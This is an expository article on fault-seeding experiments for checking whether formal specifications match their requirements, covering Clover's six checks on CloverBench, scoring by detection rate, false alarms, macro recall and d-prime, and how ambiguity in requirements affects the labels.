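# Fault-Seeding Experiments on Specification Validation

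## What specification validation is and how planted faults test it

A formal specification states exactly what a computer program must do, or what a mathematical theorem asserts, in a notation that a machine can check. Its author normally starts from a requirement, which states the same thing in ordinary language. A verifier can then prove that a program satisfies the specification on every possible input, and a proof assistant does the corresponding job for theorems. Specification validation is a separate check that the specification expresses what its author meant. Fault-seeding experiments measure how well different validation techniques work. An experimenter plants known errors in correct specifications, gives them to the person or tool doing the checking, and counts how many of the errors are found.

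### Verification and validation

In 1984, Barry Boehm described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that compares specifications with requirements, traces the distinction to him.

The usual example is a program that must sort a list of numbers. A newcomer to Dafny, a programming language in which specifications are written alongside the code, might write a single postcondition (a condition that must hold when the program finishes) requiring each item of the output to be less than or equal to the next. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing specifications from the systems conference OSDI, pairs this specification with a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof succeeds. A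 program that returned [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2] would also meet the specification. A second postcondition fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Here the verifier correctly established that the program satisfies the specification, but it was never given the requirement. A better verifier would not solve this, because the specification has to be compared with what somebody intended. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a specification correct and that checking one will always be a matter of best effort. Lahiri (2026) makes the same point in *Intent Formalization*, arguing that the user is the only "oracle" for a specification, using the software testing term for whatever supplies the right answer.

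### Too weak, too strong, or about something else

A specification is faithful if it means the same thing as its requirement. A well-formed specification that means something different is a misformalization, and this can happen in more than one way.

The newcomer's sorting specification is too weak, since it admits programs that nobody would want. A specification is too strong when it rules out behaviour that the author would have accepted. Goldweber and colleagues give an extreme example, in which they replace the condition on the items with a requirement that the output equal the input. Only a list that is already sorted can satisfy this, so no sorting program will pass. The developer then has a failed proof, and the fault could be in the program, the proof or the specification. A specification that is only slightly too strong is harder to notice. Suppose customers must be sorted by age,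 but the specification also requires customers of the same age to appear alphabetically. A program can do that and the proof succeeds, so the only symptom is that the verifier rejects other programs that would have been acceptable.

A specification can also describe the wrong thing altogether. Amster and colleagues give a Dafny contract (the conditions attached to a piece of code) for a method that should remove the front element of an array. Because one index is off, the contract instead describes an array without its *last* element. It is both too weak and too strong, because it allows a program that removes the last element and rules out the intended program.

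A proof checker accepts any of these faulty specifications as long as the program under examination meets it. In the Dafny part of Amster and colleagues' benchmark, every faulty contract passes verification by design. Real systems have had this problem too. Goldweber and colleagues recount that in January 2022 Notional Finance, which runs financial contracts as programs on a blockchain, found that a contract it had already verified and deployed had a flaw that allowed double spending. Part of the specification had placed no real constraint on the program, and manual inspection had missed this.

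Language models now write specifications as well as code, as Lahiri describes, so a verifier can receive a specification that no person wrote. Some proposals for safe AI also depend on specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a proof that their effects on a modelled world stay within a mathematical definition of what is acceptable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes with similar aims.

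### The techniques

In *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 research seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that little is understood about how to validate specifications. Many validation techniques exist, though.

Most developers check a specification by reading the formula. Defenders of this practice argue that a specification is shorter than the program and the proof, so a careful person can inspect all of it. But the sorting example still misleads newcomers, even though it is only two lines long.

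Back-translation turns the formal specification back into English so that it can be compared with the English requirement. In the version that Amster and colleagues built, one language model writes the translation without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two. They withhold the requirement from the first model because a translator that knows the intended meaning is liable to read it into the formula. For the faulty array contract, the translation described "all elements except the last one", which clearly conflicts with a requirement about the front.

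A direct judge does the same job with a single call to a model, which receives the requirement and the formal specification together and judges whether they agree. This is simpler, but Amster and colleagues object that a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to read the formula as describing sorting, which biases it towards agreement.

Scenarios replace the general formula with a concrete case. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about them. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] share [2,2]. By answering no, the user establishes that the result should contain each element once. A model can also write the cases. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) presents a system that generates test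 inputs from each requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the specification gets wrong.

Logical sanity checks look for defects that don't depend on what the author intended. Two such defects are a specification that every system satisfies and one that no system can satisfy. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that a checker can detect either without knowing anything about the system. A subtler check looks for vacuity, where a specification holds for a trivial reason. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, use the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody ever makes a request. They quote earlier hardware verification researchers, who reported that in their experience about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, always because of a real problem somewhere. IronSpec includes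 a sanity check that warns when a specification fails to tie a program's output to its input, as the newcomer's sorting specification does. The faulty array contract ties the output completely to the input, but to the wrong part of it. A sanity check can't detect this error because it doesn't consult the requirement.

Finally, mutation makes a small change to the program or the specification and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds after a change that should have made it fail, the specification probably leaves some behavior unspecified.

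### How would anyone know that a technique works?

There is a plausible account of why each technique should catch errors, but it is difficult to test on live projects. If a team reads its specification carefully and finds nothing wrong, the specification may be faithful, or the team may have missed an error. To tell which, the team would already need to know whether the specification was faithful, which is what it set out to learn.

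Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs across six verified systems. This is good evidence that their techniques find some bugs, but the share they find is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs those six specifications contained.

Krishnamurthi and Nelson point out in *The Human in Formal Methods* that this difficulty disappears in the classroom. A teacher who sets a specification exercise already has the answer, whereas people in industry rarely write a specification that exactly matches an existing one. The teacher can also prepare correct and faulty specifications in advance and score a student's examples by how well they separate the two.

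In fault seeding, the experimenter starts with a requirement and a specification that agree, then alters one of them so that they no longer do. The experimenter therefore knows the right verdict in advance. (The Clover benchmark of small Dafny programs is a widely reused example.) A validator, which can be a person, a model or a procedure, then judges the pair. Its detection rate is the share of faulty specifications it rejects. The experiment must also include faithful specifications, because a validator that rejected everything would catch every fault.

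The idea came from ordinary software, and before that from wildlife biology. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a technical report of January 1977 for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the suggestion that programmers estimate the number of bugs in a program in the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. A biologist adds marked fish to the lake, later draws a sample, and looks at how many in the sample carry the mark. In the software version somebody plants *t* errors. A debugger who does not know which errors these are finds *s* errors, of which *c* turn out to be planted. If planted and original errors are equally easy to find, the planted share of the sample, *c/s*, should roughly equal the planted share of the whole, *t/N*, where *N* is the total number of errors. Hence

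*N* ≈ *s* × *t* / *c*,

and subtracting *t* leaves the estimate of the original errors.

Suppose a program has 80 errors of its own and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted. The estimate is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83 errors in all, which leaves 63 original ones against a true 80. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly right. When the numbers are this small, finding one planted error more or less can change the estimate a good deal. Studies of validation mostly need only the simpler ratio *c/t*, the share of planted errors found, here 30%. That ratio is informative about the original errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to find, and the 1977 report warned that some errors seem to be consistently hard to find.

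*Mutation testing* made fault planting mechanical. Jia and Harman's survey traces the technique to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. A mutation operator is a fixed rule for changing the text of a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and each altered copy is a mutant. The tester runs a set of tests on every mutant and grades the tests by their mutation score, the share of mutants that at least one test distinguishes from the original. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, states that any conclusion from such a score depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones. Fault seeding for validation applies the same method with a specification in place of the program and a validator in place of the tests.

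### Two uses of mutation

"Mutation" has two uses in the literature on specifications, and they answer different questions.

Planted faults can be used to test whether a specification is strong enough, by altering the program and checking whether the altered version, called a mutant, still passes verification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this for Dafny. Its opening example is a program that returns the elements common to two arrays, with a specification requiring that every element of the result belong to both. Deleting the code that adds elements to the result leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and the verifier still accepts it. The specification also needed to require that every element belonging to both arrays appear in the result. A mutant that passes is only a hint that the specification is too weak, because it may be an equivalent mutant,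 which behaves the same as the original program despite the change to its text.

This method measures a specification against the existing program, so it can miss a mistake that both share. In the earlier example, the contract describes an array without its last element, when it should describe one without its first. Suppose the program also removes the last element. The contract fully determines the output, so every mutant that returns something different fails verification, and the incorrect specification gets a perfect score.

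The other use of planted faults is to test whether a validator notices errors. The experimenter damages a specification, for instance by replacing "for all" with "there exists" or by negating a theorem, and gives it to the validator along with the original requirement. The resulting score measures only the validator, because the experimenter already knew which specifications were faulty.

Whether a study changes the program or the specification does not reliably indicate which of the two purposes it serves. Goldweber and colleagues mutate specifications to test the specifications themselves. They make the specification stricter and rerun the existing proof, and if the unchanged program still passes, the original required less than the program delivers. The developer must then decide whether that slack was intended. Vacuity checking is similar, and a survey of *sanity checks in formal verification*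 argues that it is essentially the same operation as measuring coverage, in which the checker mutates the system instead. In all these cases nobody knows at the outset whether the specification is faithful, whereas in a fault-seeding experiment the experimenter does know and can therefore grade a validator. That validator can itself be a mutation tool. For example, an experimenter could give IronSpec a set of specifications with planted faults and count how many it flags.

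## A complete experiment and how it is scored

In *Clover*, Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) proposed a checker for programs written by a language model and tested it on programs in which they had planted errors. The experiment is small enough to follow from start to finish. The scores are for GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed, but the programs and faults are still in use. Amster and colleagues built the Dafny part of their 2026 benchmark from them.

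### Three texts and six checks

The benchmark, CloverBench, consists of 60 small, textbook-style Dafny programs. Each has a requirement in English, a contract and the code. Sun and colleagues call the requirement the docstring and the contract the annotations, and the checks below use those names. For the program *maxArray*, the requirement is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a." The contract's precondition is that the array is not empty, and its two postconditions are that *m* is at least as large as every element and that some element equals *m*. The code walks through the array and keeps the largest value so far.

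Sun and colleagues wrote each program by hand and manually checked that its three parts agree. They also made sure that the requirement and the contract each specify exactly one output for every permitted input, so any loss of information from either text is a fault.

Clover compares each pair of texts in both directions, which makes six checks. One is ordinary verification. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one text from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original.

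| Check | GPT-4 receives | GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | nothing | nothing | Dafny verifies the code against the contract |
| anno-complete | contract | code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
| doc2anno | requirement | contract | Dafny tries to prove the two contracts equivalent |
| anno2doc | contract | requirement | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts match |
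| doc2code | requirement | code | Both programs run on five test inputs |
| code2doc | code | requirement | GPT-4 judges whether the two texts match |

The anno2doc check is back-translation, and the doc2anno check amounts to formalizing the requirement a second time. Sun and colleagues replaced the programs' names with meaningless ones before running the checks, because GPT-4 could often use a descriptive name to write the right code from an incomplete text.

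The comparisons err in different directions. Dafny proves two contracts equivalent only if they are, but it sometimes fails to find a proof that exists. This happened with a program that tests whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, where GPT-4's contract described the right property in a different form. By contrast, GPT-4 tends to pass a pair of English texts unless they contradict each other.

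### Four ways to corrupt a program

There are eight ways to choose which of the three texts to change, including changing none. Sun and colleagues wanted faults that ordinary verification would miss, so they ruled out changing the code alone or the code and the requirement, since the code would then violate its contract. They also ruled out changing all three, which yields either nonsense or a different correct program. Four classes of change remain, and they made one version of every program for each class. The examples below use *maxArray* to illustrate the kind of change involved.

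Class C1 changes only the requirement. For example, the requirement might become "a value at least as large as every element", without the condition that the value occurs in the array. The four checks that involve the requirement could detect this change, but the anno-complete check couldn't, because it compares the contract with the code and both are unchanged.

Class C2 weakens only the contract, for instance by deleting the postcondition that some element equals *m*. A program that returned the largest element plus one would then satisfy the contract. The doc2anno, anno2doc and anno-complete checks could detect the change. The class contains no postconditions that are too strong, because the original contract already fixes the output and a stricter one would either change nothing or fail verification.

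Class C3 weakens the requirement and the contract together, so that they still agree with each other, while the code still returns the true maximum. The only checks that could detect this are anno-complete, doc2code and code2doc, which compare the code with something else. A validator that receives only the requirement and the contract ought to accept a C3 pair, because the two agree. Amster and colleagues reuse the other three classes but not C3.

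Class C6 changes the code and the contract together, but not the requirement. For example, the code and the contract might both now describe the minimum. The contract that specifies removing the last element of an array, when the requirement is to remove the first, also belongs to this class because it could pass verification only if the code had changed too. The four checks that involve the requirement could detect the conflict.

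All 240 corrupted programs therefore pass anno-sound.

### What the checks caught

Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks, and none of the corrupted programs did. Clover also rejected 15 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one try. It rejected 8 when each check had ten tries and passed if any of them succeeded.

The two checks that compare the requirement with the contract gave these results, as numbers of programs rejected out of 60:

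| Version | anno2doc, one try | anno2doc, ten tries | doc2anno, one try | doc2anno, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| C1 (requirement changed) | 42 | 34 | 57 | 54 |
| C2 (contract weakened) | 24 | 13 | 60 | 60 |
| C3 (both weakened) | 24 | 4 | 44 | 30 |
| C6 (contract and code changed) | 42 | 27 | 60 | 60 |

Sun and colleagues print the anno2doc result for C2 and C3 with one try as 60%, but 24 out of 60 is 40%.

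Back-translation never rejected a correct program, but it missed most of the weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to the comparison step. GPT-4 was good at noticing contradictions between two descriptions but often overlooked omissions, and a weakened contract by definition omits something.

Formalizing the requirement again did much better on C2 and C6, because a proof of equivalence fails if something has been omitted. But it also rejected nine correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. A failed reconstruction and a detected fault produce the same verdict, so some of the rejections in the C2 and C6 rows are probably failed reconstructions too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes more generally that a round trip doesn't always reliably show whether the original translation was correct.

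In the C3 row, neither doc2anno nor anno2doc had a fault to find, yet doc2anno rejected 44 programs with one try and 30 with ten. One likely reason is that GPT-4 supplied the missing condition from its general knowledge of such programs, and so produced a stronger contract than the weakened one. With ten tries, 12 of the 60 C3 programs failed only doc2anno, or doc2anno and anno2doc, and all 12 passed the checks that could have detected the fault. With a more literal model doing the reconstruction, Clover might well have accepted those 12, which would have lowered its C3 score from 60 out of 60 to 48.

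A second correction comes from looking at all versions of a program together. With ten tries, Clover rejected every version of eight programs, the correct one and all four corrupted ones, so its verdicts on those eight carried no information. It distinguished the correct version from the corrupted ones for the other 52.

Extra tries make every check more lenient, for faulty programs as well as correct ones. If each try passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one pass in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Sun and colleagues give 30% as an example of a reasonable chance that one try correctly reconstructs a consistent text, and ten tries raise that to 97%. If a faulty program has a 1% chance of slipping through on each try, ten tries raise it to about 10%, which may be an acceptable trade-off. A 10% chance per try rises to 65%. Sun and colleagues' theoretical case for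 Clover assumes that a faulty program's chance of slipping through is negligible, though they acknowledge that in practice it might not be. It clearly wasn't for anno2doc, since ten tries cut its detections in C2 from 24 to 13, and it had no false alarms for the extra tries to remove.

### From counts to scores

Each validator in an experiment of this kind is scored by its detection rate, *D*, and its false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of faithful specifications it rejects.

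A detection rate and a false-alarm rate are not much use without each other. Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on the 60 correct programs with an open model, CodeLlama-34b, in place of GPT-4, and this version accepted only 2. It would miss very few faults, because it accepts almost nothing. They also tried Clover with GPT-4 on 41 correct programs in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and it accepted 36 with ten tries. They report no corrupted Verus programs, so that experiment gives a false-alarm rate but no detection rate.

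Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on the mix of items. CloverBench has four corrupted programs for every correct one, so a validator that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time. Macro recall avoids this by averaging the two kinds of success:

macro recall = (*D* + 1 − *F*) / 2

A validator that rejects everything scores 50%, and so does one that accepts everything or tosses a coin.

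The two checks in the table with one try are scored here without C3, where they had nothing to find. Back-translation rejected 108 of the 180 remaining corrupted programs and none of the 60 correct ones, so *D* is 60%, *F* is zero and macro recall is 80%. Formalizing again rejected 177 of the corrupted programs and 9 of the correct ones, so *D* is 98%, *F* is 15% and macro recall is 92%. As an indication of how much models have improved, Amster and colleagues report 91% in 2026 for a single call to one model, without reconstruction, on a set that also contains control rewrites (harmless changes of wording).

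Macro recall mixes up two things that are worth separating. One is how well a validator can tell faulty specifications from faithful ones. The other is how much suspicion it takes before it rejects. Signal detection theory, which began with radar operators and is now common in psychology, treats them separately. Imagine that the validator assigns each specification a degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies among the faithful ones along a bell curve, and among the faulty ones along a curve of the same shape, shifted upwards. The validator rejects whatever lies above some threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

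*d*′ = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64. A validator that can't tell the two groups apart has a *d*′ of zero wherever it sets its threshold. The position of the threshold is the response criterion:

*c* = −[*z*(*D*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A criterion of zero lies midway between the curves. A positive value means the validator tends not to reject, and a negative value means it rejects readily.

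The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a rejection to each count and one item to each total. With that adjustment, back-translation has a *d*′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of 1.1, while formalizing again (doc2anno) has a *d*′ of about 3.1 and a criterion of −0.5. So doc2anno was somewhat better at telling the groups apart, but most of the visible difference between the checks was in how readily they rejected. The figure for back-translation is uncertain because it depends on an adjustment to a count of zero. Suspicion also may not follow two bell curves of equal width, as the formula assumes, particularly when one group combines faults as different as those in C1, C2 and C6.

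### What a score means when faults are rare

None of these scores depends on the base rate, the share of specifications that are faulty to begin with. People who act on a validator's verdicts also need to know the base rate.

Suppose two validators check the same 1,000 specifications, 10% of which are faulty. Validator A detects 95% of faults and raises false alarms on 30% of faithful specifications. Validator B detects 80% and raises false alarms on 5%.

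| | Validator A | Validator B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Macro recall | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| *d*′ | 2.17 | 2.49 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.56 | 0.40 |
| Faults caught, of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 270 | 45 |
| Total alarms | 365 | 125 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 26% | 64% |

Someone has to investigate each alarm. A requires 365 investigations, nearly three quarters of them for false alarms, and misses 5 faults. B requires 125 investigations and misses 20 faults.

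B has the higher macro recall and the higher *d*′, but switching from B to A catches 15 more faults and raises 225 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra fault. A is therefore the better choice for a team that would rather investigate 15 false alarms than miss one fault, as may well be true of a team verifying a contract that holds other people's money. The number of false alarms per extra fault also depends on the base rate. It would be about 4 if 30% of the specifications were faulty, and 165 if 1% were.

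Macro recall gives equal weight to a percentage point in the detection rate and a percentage point in the false-alarm rate. When 10% of specifications are faulty, a missed fault therefore counts nine times as much as a false alarm.

The advantage of *d*′ is that we can use it to predict how a validator would perform at a different threshold. If B were adjusted to reject more readily, until its false-alarm rate reached A's 30%, then under the bell-curve model it would detect about 97.5% of faults, which is more than A detects at that rate. This only helps if B has an adjustable threshold, and many validators return only a yes or no.

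The share of Clover's rejections that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of faulty programs. On CloverBench, where four fifths of the programs were faulty, Clover rejected 248 programs with ten tries, and 240 of those rejections (97%) were correct. If the base rate were 10% and Clover's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would reject 220 of every 1,000 programs, and only 100 of those rejections (45%) would be correct.

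Sun and colleagues provide one estimate of a realistic base rate of faults, because they also ran Clover on an existing collection of 50 Dafny programs in which they had planted no faults. They set 17 aside as unsuitable, mostly because those programs used helper functions. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected 9. On inspection, all 24 accepted programs were correct and 6 of the 9 rejected ones were faulty. So 18% of the 33 programs were faulty, although other researchers had offered the collection as correct. In most of the six, the precondition contradicted the requirement, for example by excluding empty arrays that the requirement allowed. Another was supposed to test whether a number is a perfect square, but its contract was so weak that a program could satisfy it by always returning false.

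Amster and colleagues cite a hand audit of a larger benchmark for verified programming. About a tenth of the benchmark's specifications were too weak, and another sixth were poor translations of the task.

When a model writes the contract, the rate can be much higher. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the contract and the code from the requirement, 20 times for each of their 60 programs. Of the 1,200 results, 652 were wrong. Clover accepted none of those and rejected 58 of the 548 correct ones. This is encouraging because nobody planted these errors, but the counts don't separate out the results that Dafny's verifier alone would have rejected.

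### How much sixty programs can establish

A detection rate of 100% in a small experiment doesn't show that the true rate is 100%. If a validator misses a share *m* of some class of faults, the chance that it misses none of 60 is (1 − *m*)^60. That chance is 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so a perfect score on 60 programs is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true miss rate of nearly one in twenty. For zero misses in *n* trials, this upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/*n*. By the exact calculation, catching all six faulty programs in the outside collection is compatible with missing 39% of such faults.

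The false-alarm rates are no more precise. Eight of 60 correct programs were rejected, which is 13%, with a standard 95% interval of 7% to 24%. In the example of 1,000 specifications, that range means about 60 to 220 false alarms.

The 240 corrupted programs are four versions of the same 60, and results for different versions of a program tend to agree. The approximation therefore can't be applied to all 240 together, which would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1.25%. For example, GPT-4 never rebuilt working code from the contract of a program called *convert_map_key*, so anno-complete rejected all five versions of it, even with ten tries. Two of those versions, the correct one and C1, have the original contract and the original code. Results from the six checks are also related. If the checks failed independently, their individual pass rates imply that 59% of the correct programs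 would have passed all six with one try, but 75% did, because easy programs tend to pass every check.

The usual correction reduces the effective sample size. If each program contributes four versions, and the correlation between verdicts on versions of one program is *r*, then 240 versions are equivalent to about 240 / (1 + 3*r*) independent ones. That gives 240 when *r* is 0, 96 when it is 0.5, and 60 when it is 1, with upper limits on the miss rate of roughly 1%, 3% and 5%. When a validator makes no mistakes on the faulty items, an analyst can't estimate *r* from the data, so the cautious choice is to count programs rather than versions. When there are some mistakes, the analyst can resample whole programs, keeping each program's versions together, and see how much the score varies.

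These intervals account only for sampling error. Sun and colleagues wrote their 60 short programs themselves instead of drawing them at random from the specifications people write, so the intervals can't be used to extend the result to a ten-page contract.

### Estimating the faults that remain

A team can also use planted faults to estimate how many real faults remain, which is why Mills proposed them. Suppose the team plants 20 faults in a set of specifications, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 6 real faults. The reviewers found 75% of the planted faults. If they also found 75% of the real ones, there were 6 / 0.75 = 8 real faults, and 2 have not been found.

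*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to attach correct confidence limits to such an estimate. The limits are wide when the numbers are this small. If the 21 faults found are treated as a random draw from all the faults present, the reviewers would find 6 or fewer of 14 real faults about 6% of the time. The data therefore don't rule out 14 real faults at the 95% level, so 8 could remain instead of the estimated 2.

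That calculation still assumes that real and planted faults are equally easy to find. Suppose the real ones are half as easy. The reviewers then caught only 37.5% of them, and 6 is 37.5% of 16. Ten faults remain, five times the first estimate. In general, if the reviewers found *r* real faults, detected a share *D* of the planted ones, and real faults are *e* times as easy to find, the estimated total is

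*R* = *r* / (*e* × *D*).

The experiment gives *r* and *D* but no information about *e*. The reviewers would have returned the same 15 and 6 in either case. A larger experiment would narrow the confidence limits around the wrong number.

Other designs plant no faults. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compares seeding with two of them. In one, testers remove each fault as they detect it, and the estimate comes from how quickly the rate of new discoveries falls. In the other, they mark each fault and leave it in place, and the estimate comes from how often later searches find the same faults again. Both use only the system's own faults, so neither estimate depends on *e*. But neither design can estimate how many faults nobody is able to notice, because those faults never enter the counts.

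## Establishing what the specification was supposed to say

Detection rates and false-alarm rates both depend on labelling each specification as faithful or unfaithful, which requires knowing what its author meant. No independent record of that intention exists. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of a requirement as the set of behaviours its user intends, and notes that only the user knows this set. Everyone else has only the requirement, which expresses the intention imperfectly. Even the user may not know the whole set, because people write requirements without thinking of every case they apply to.

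### One sentence, several formulas

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step, or at any later step. In temporal logic, G means "always", X means "in the next step" and F means "now or at some later step", so the three readings are:

- G(request → grant)
- G(request → X grant)
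- G(request → X F grant)

Suppose a system receives one request, at step 1, and issues one grant. A grant at step 1 satisfies only the first formula, a grant at step 2 satisfies the second and third, and a grant at step 5 satisfies only the third. Each formula is correct for an author who intends that meaning, and Andresel and colleagues conclude that translation from informal to formal language has no authoritative ground truth.

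This can spoil a fault-seeding experiment. An experimenter might take the second formula as the correct original and plant a fault by changing "next" to "later". Many engineers would have written the resulting formula for the same sentence. A validator that accepts it has arguably made no mistake, but the experimenter records a missed fault.

Practitioners interpret the same requirement differently. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini et al., 2021) surveyed 104 practitioners, nearly all working in Germany, about 12 conditional sentences. Some sentences described an automatic car door, some came from space agencies' documents, and some were abstract ("if event A, then event B"). For each sentence, participants answered what happens if the condition does not occur, and when the consequence occurs if it does. They disagreed about whether the condition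 was merely sufficient for the consequence or also necessary, and familiarity with the subject did not make their readings consistent. For requests and grants, the same question is whether the system may issue a grant that nobody requested, and the two possible answers turn three readings into six.

Context can narrow down what a requirement means, but much of that context usually lies outside the requirement. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) discuss the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. The rule could mean that a request needs credentials of any kind, that both ends of the connection must present certificates, or that a request needs those certificates and a signed token authorizing payments.

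### Faithfulness to a range of readings

One response is to define faithfulness without assuming a single correct formula. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, associate each natural-language statement *N* with a probability distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing it. A candidate *F* is ε-faithful if

Pr(*F* is provably equivalent to *I*) ≥ 1 − ε,

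where *I* is a formal statement drawn at random from that distribution.

Suppose 60% of competent readers think the grant can come at any later step, 30% think it must come in the next step, and 10% think it must come in the same step. The "later" formula matches a random reader 60% of the time, so it is ε-faithful only if ε is at least 0.4. No formula is 0.1-faithful to this sentence. For a clear requirement, nearly all readings are equivalent, and any of those equivalent readings would pass a strict threshold.

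This is a good account of what a label ought to mean, but nobody can look up the distribution, and Mohammad and Sheikh leave it implicit. An experiment has to use a substitute, and each available substitute relies on an assumption that sometimes fails.

### Stipulating that the original pair is correct

The easiest substitute is to treat every pair in a published benchmark of requirements and formulas as correct. Most fault-seeding studies begin this way, sometimes after inspecting the pairs, as Sun and colleagues did for CloverBench.

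An error in a supposedly faithful pair makes a good validator look bad. Let *b* be the share of supposedly faithful specifications that are actually faulty, and suppose these faults are as easy to detect as planted ones. A validator with detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F* will then appear to have a false-alarm rate of

(1 − *b*)*F* + *bD*.

If *b* is 10%, a perfect validator appears to have a false-alarm rate of 10% on faithful specifications. A validator that never raises a false alarm but catches only half of all faults appears to have a rate of 5%.

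Published pairs of English sentences and temporal-logic formulas contain errors. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, audited four datasets of such pairs and removed 18 pairs (5.7%) because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed meaning when they applied it to finite runs. The share with wrong formulas is therefore smaller than 5.7%.

Ambiguity affected far more pairs. One sentence reads "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. Under a strict reading, the robot must not enter AP2 before it has been to AP1, while a looser reading allows an earlier visit to AP2. The datasets consistently use the looser reading. Saha and colleagues favor the strict one, arguing that the writer must have included "first" for a reason. They removed 60 pairs, 31% of the two affected datasets, because the two readings gave different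 formulas. They also had to replace an unclear reference in seven other sentences. One of these told the robot to "enter and remain there", and a reader could tell which place "there" meant only from the formula. A validator could interpret such a sentence sensibly and still disagree with the label.

Mathematical benchmarks have similar problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks written in Lean, a proof assistant, and got 4,833 findings. Many are warnings that need human judgement, but 398 come with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate.

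Some of the errors are in the English problem statements, where even a perfect translation would not match what the author intended. One problem defines *u* as *y* − 2*x* and gives the general solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, but the left-hand side should be *u* + *x*√3. The solution *x* = 1, *y* = 4 has *u* = 2, which fits the corrected formula with *n* = 1 and doesn't fit the printed one for any *n*. The Lean version copies this mistake and also omits the condition that *u* = *y* − 2*x*.

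### Proving equivalence to a reference

When the specification under test is newly written rather than a damaged copy of an original, a researcher can compare it with a reference formalization. A word-for-word comparison would reject many correct specifications, because the same meaning can be formalized in many ways. Researchers usually have a prover try to show that each specification implies the other, although the prover may miss a proof that exists, as in Clover.

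*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by preparing part of the proof in advance. The benchmark has 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level. For each reference theorem, a language model proposes a set of smaller theorems, called shadows, and experts review them. Each shadow must follow from the reference, and together the shadows must imply it. If the reference is "A implies both B₁ and B₂", the shadows could be "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". Lean verifies that the set is complete.

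A candidate passes if it implies every shadow (the forward check) and the shadows together imply it (the backward check). A candidate that omits B₂ fails the forward check against the second shadow, and one that adds an unwanted conclusion fails the backward check. Passing both checks still means being equivalent to the reference, but Lean now has smaller steps to check.

Two experts independently judged the candidates that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, and settled disagreements by discussion. The published rates imply that 242 candidates compiled and that the experts considered 43 of them faithful.

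| Method | Agreement with experts | Faithful candidates accepted, of 43 | Unfaithful candidates rejected, of 199 | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow theorems | 98.8% | 40 | 199 | 97% |
| Equivalence proving (BEq+) | 80.6% | 8 | 187 | 56% |
| Majority vote of three models | 78.5% | 4 | 186 | 51% |
| Compilation alone | 17.8% | 43 | 0 | 50% |

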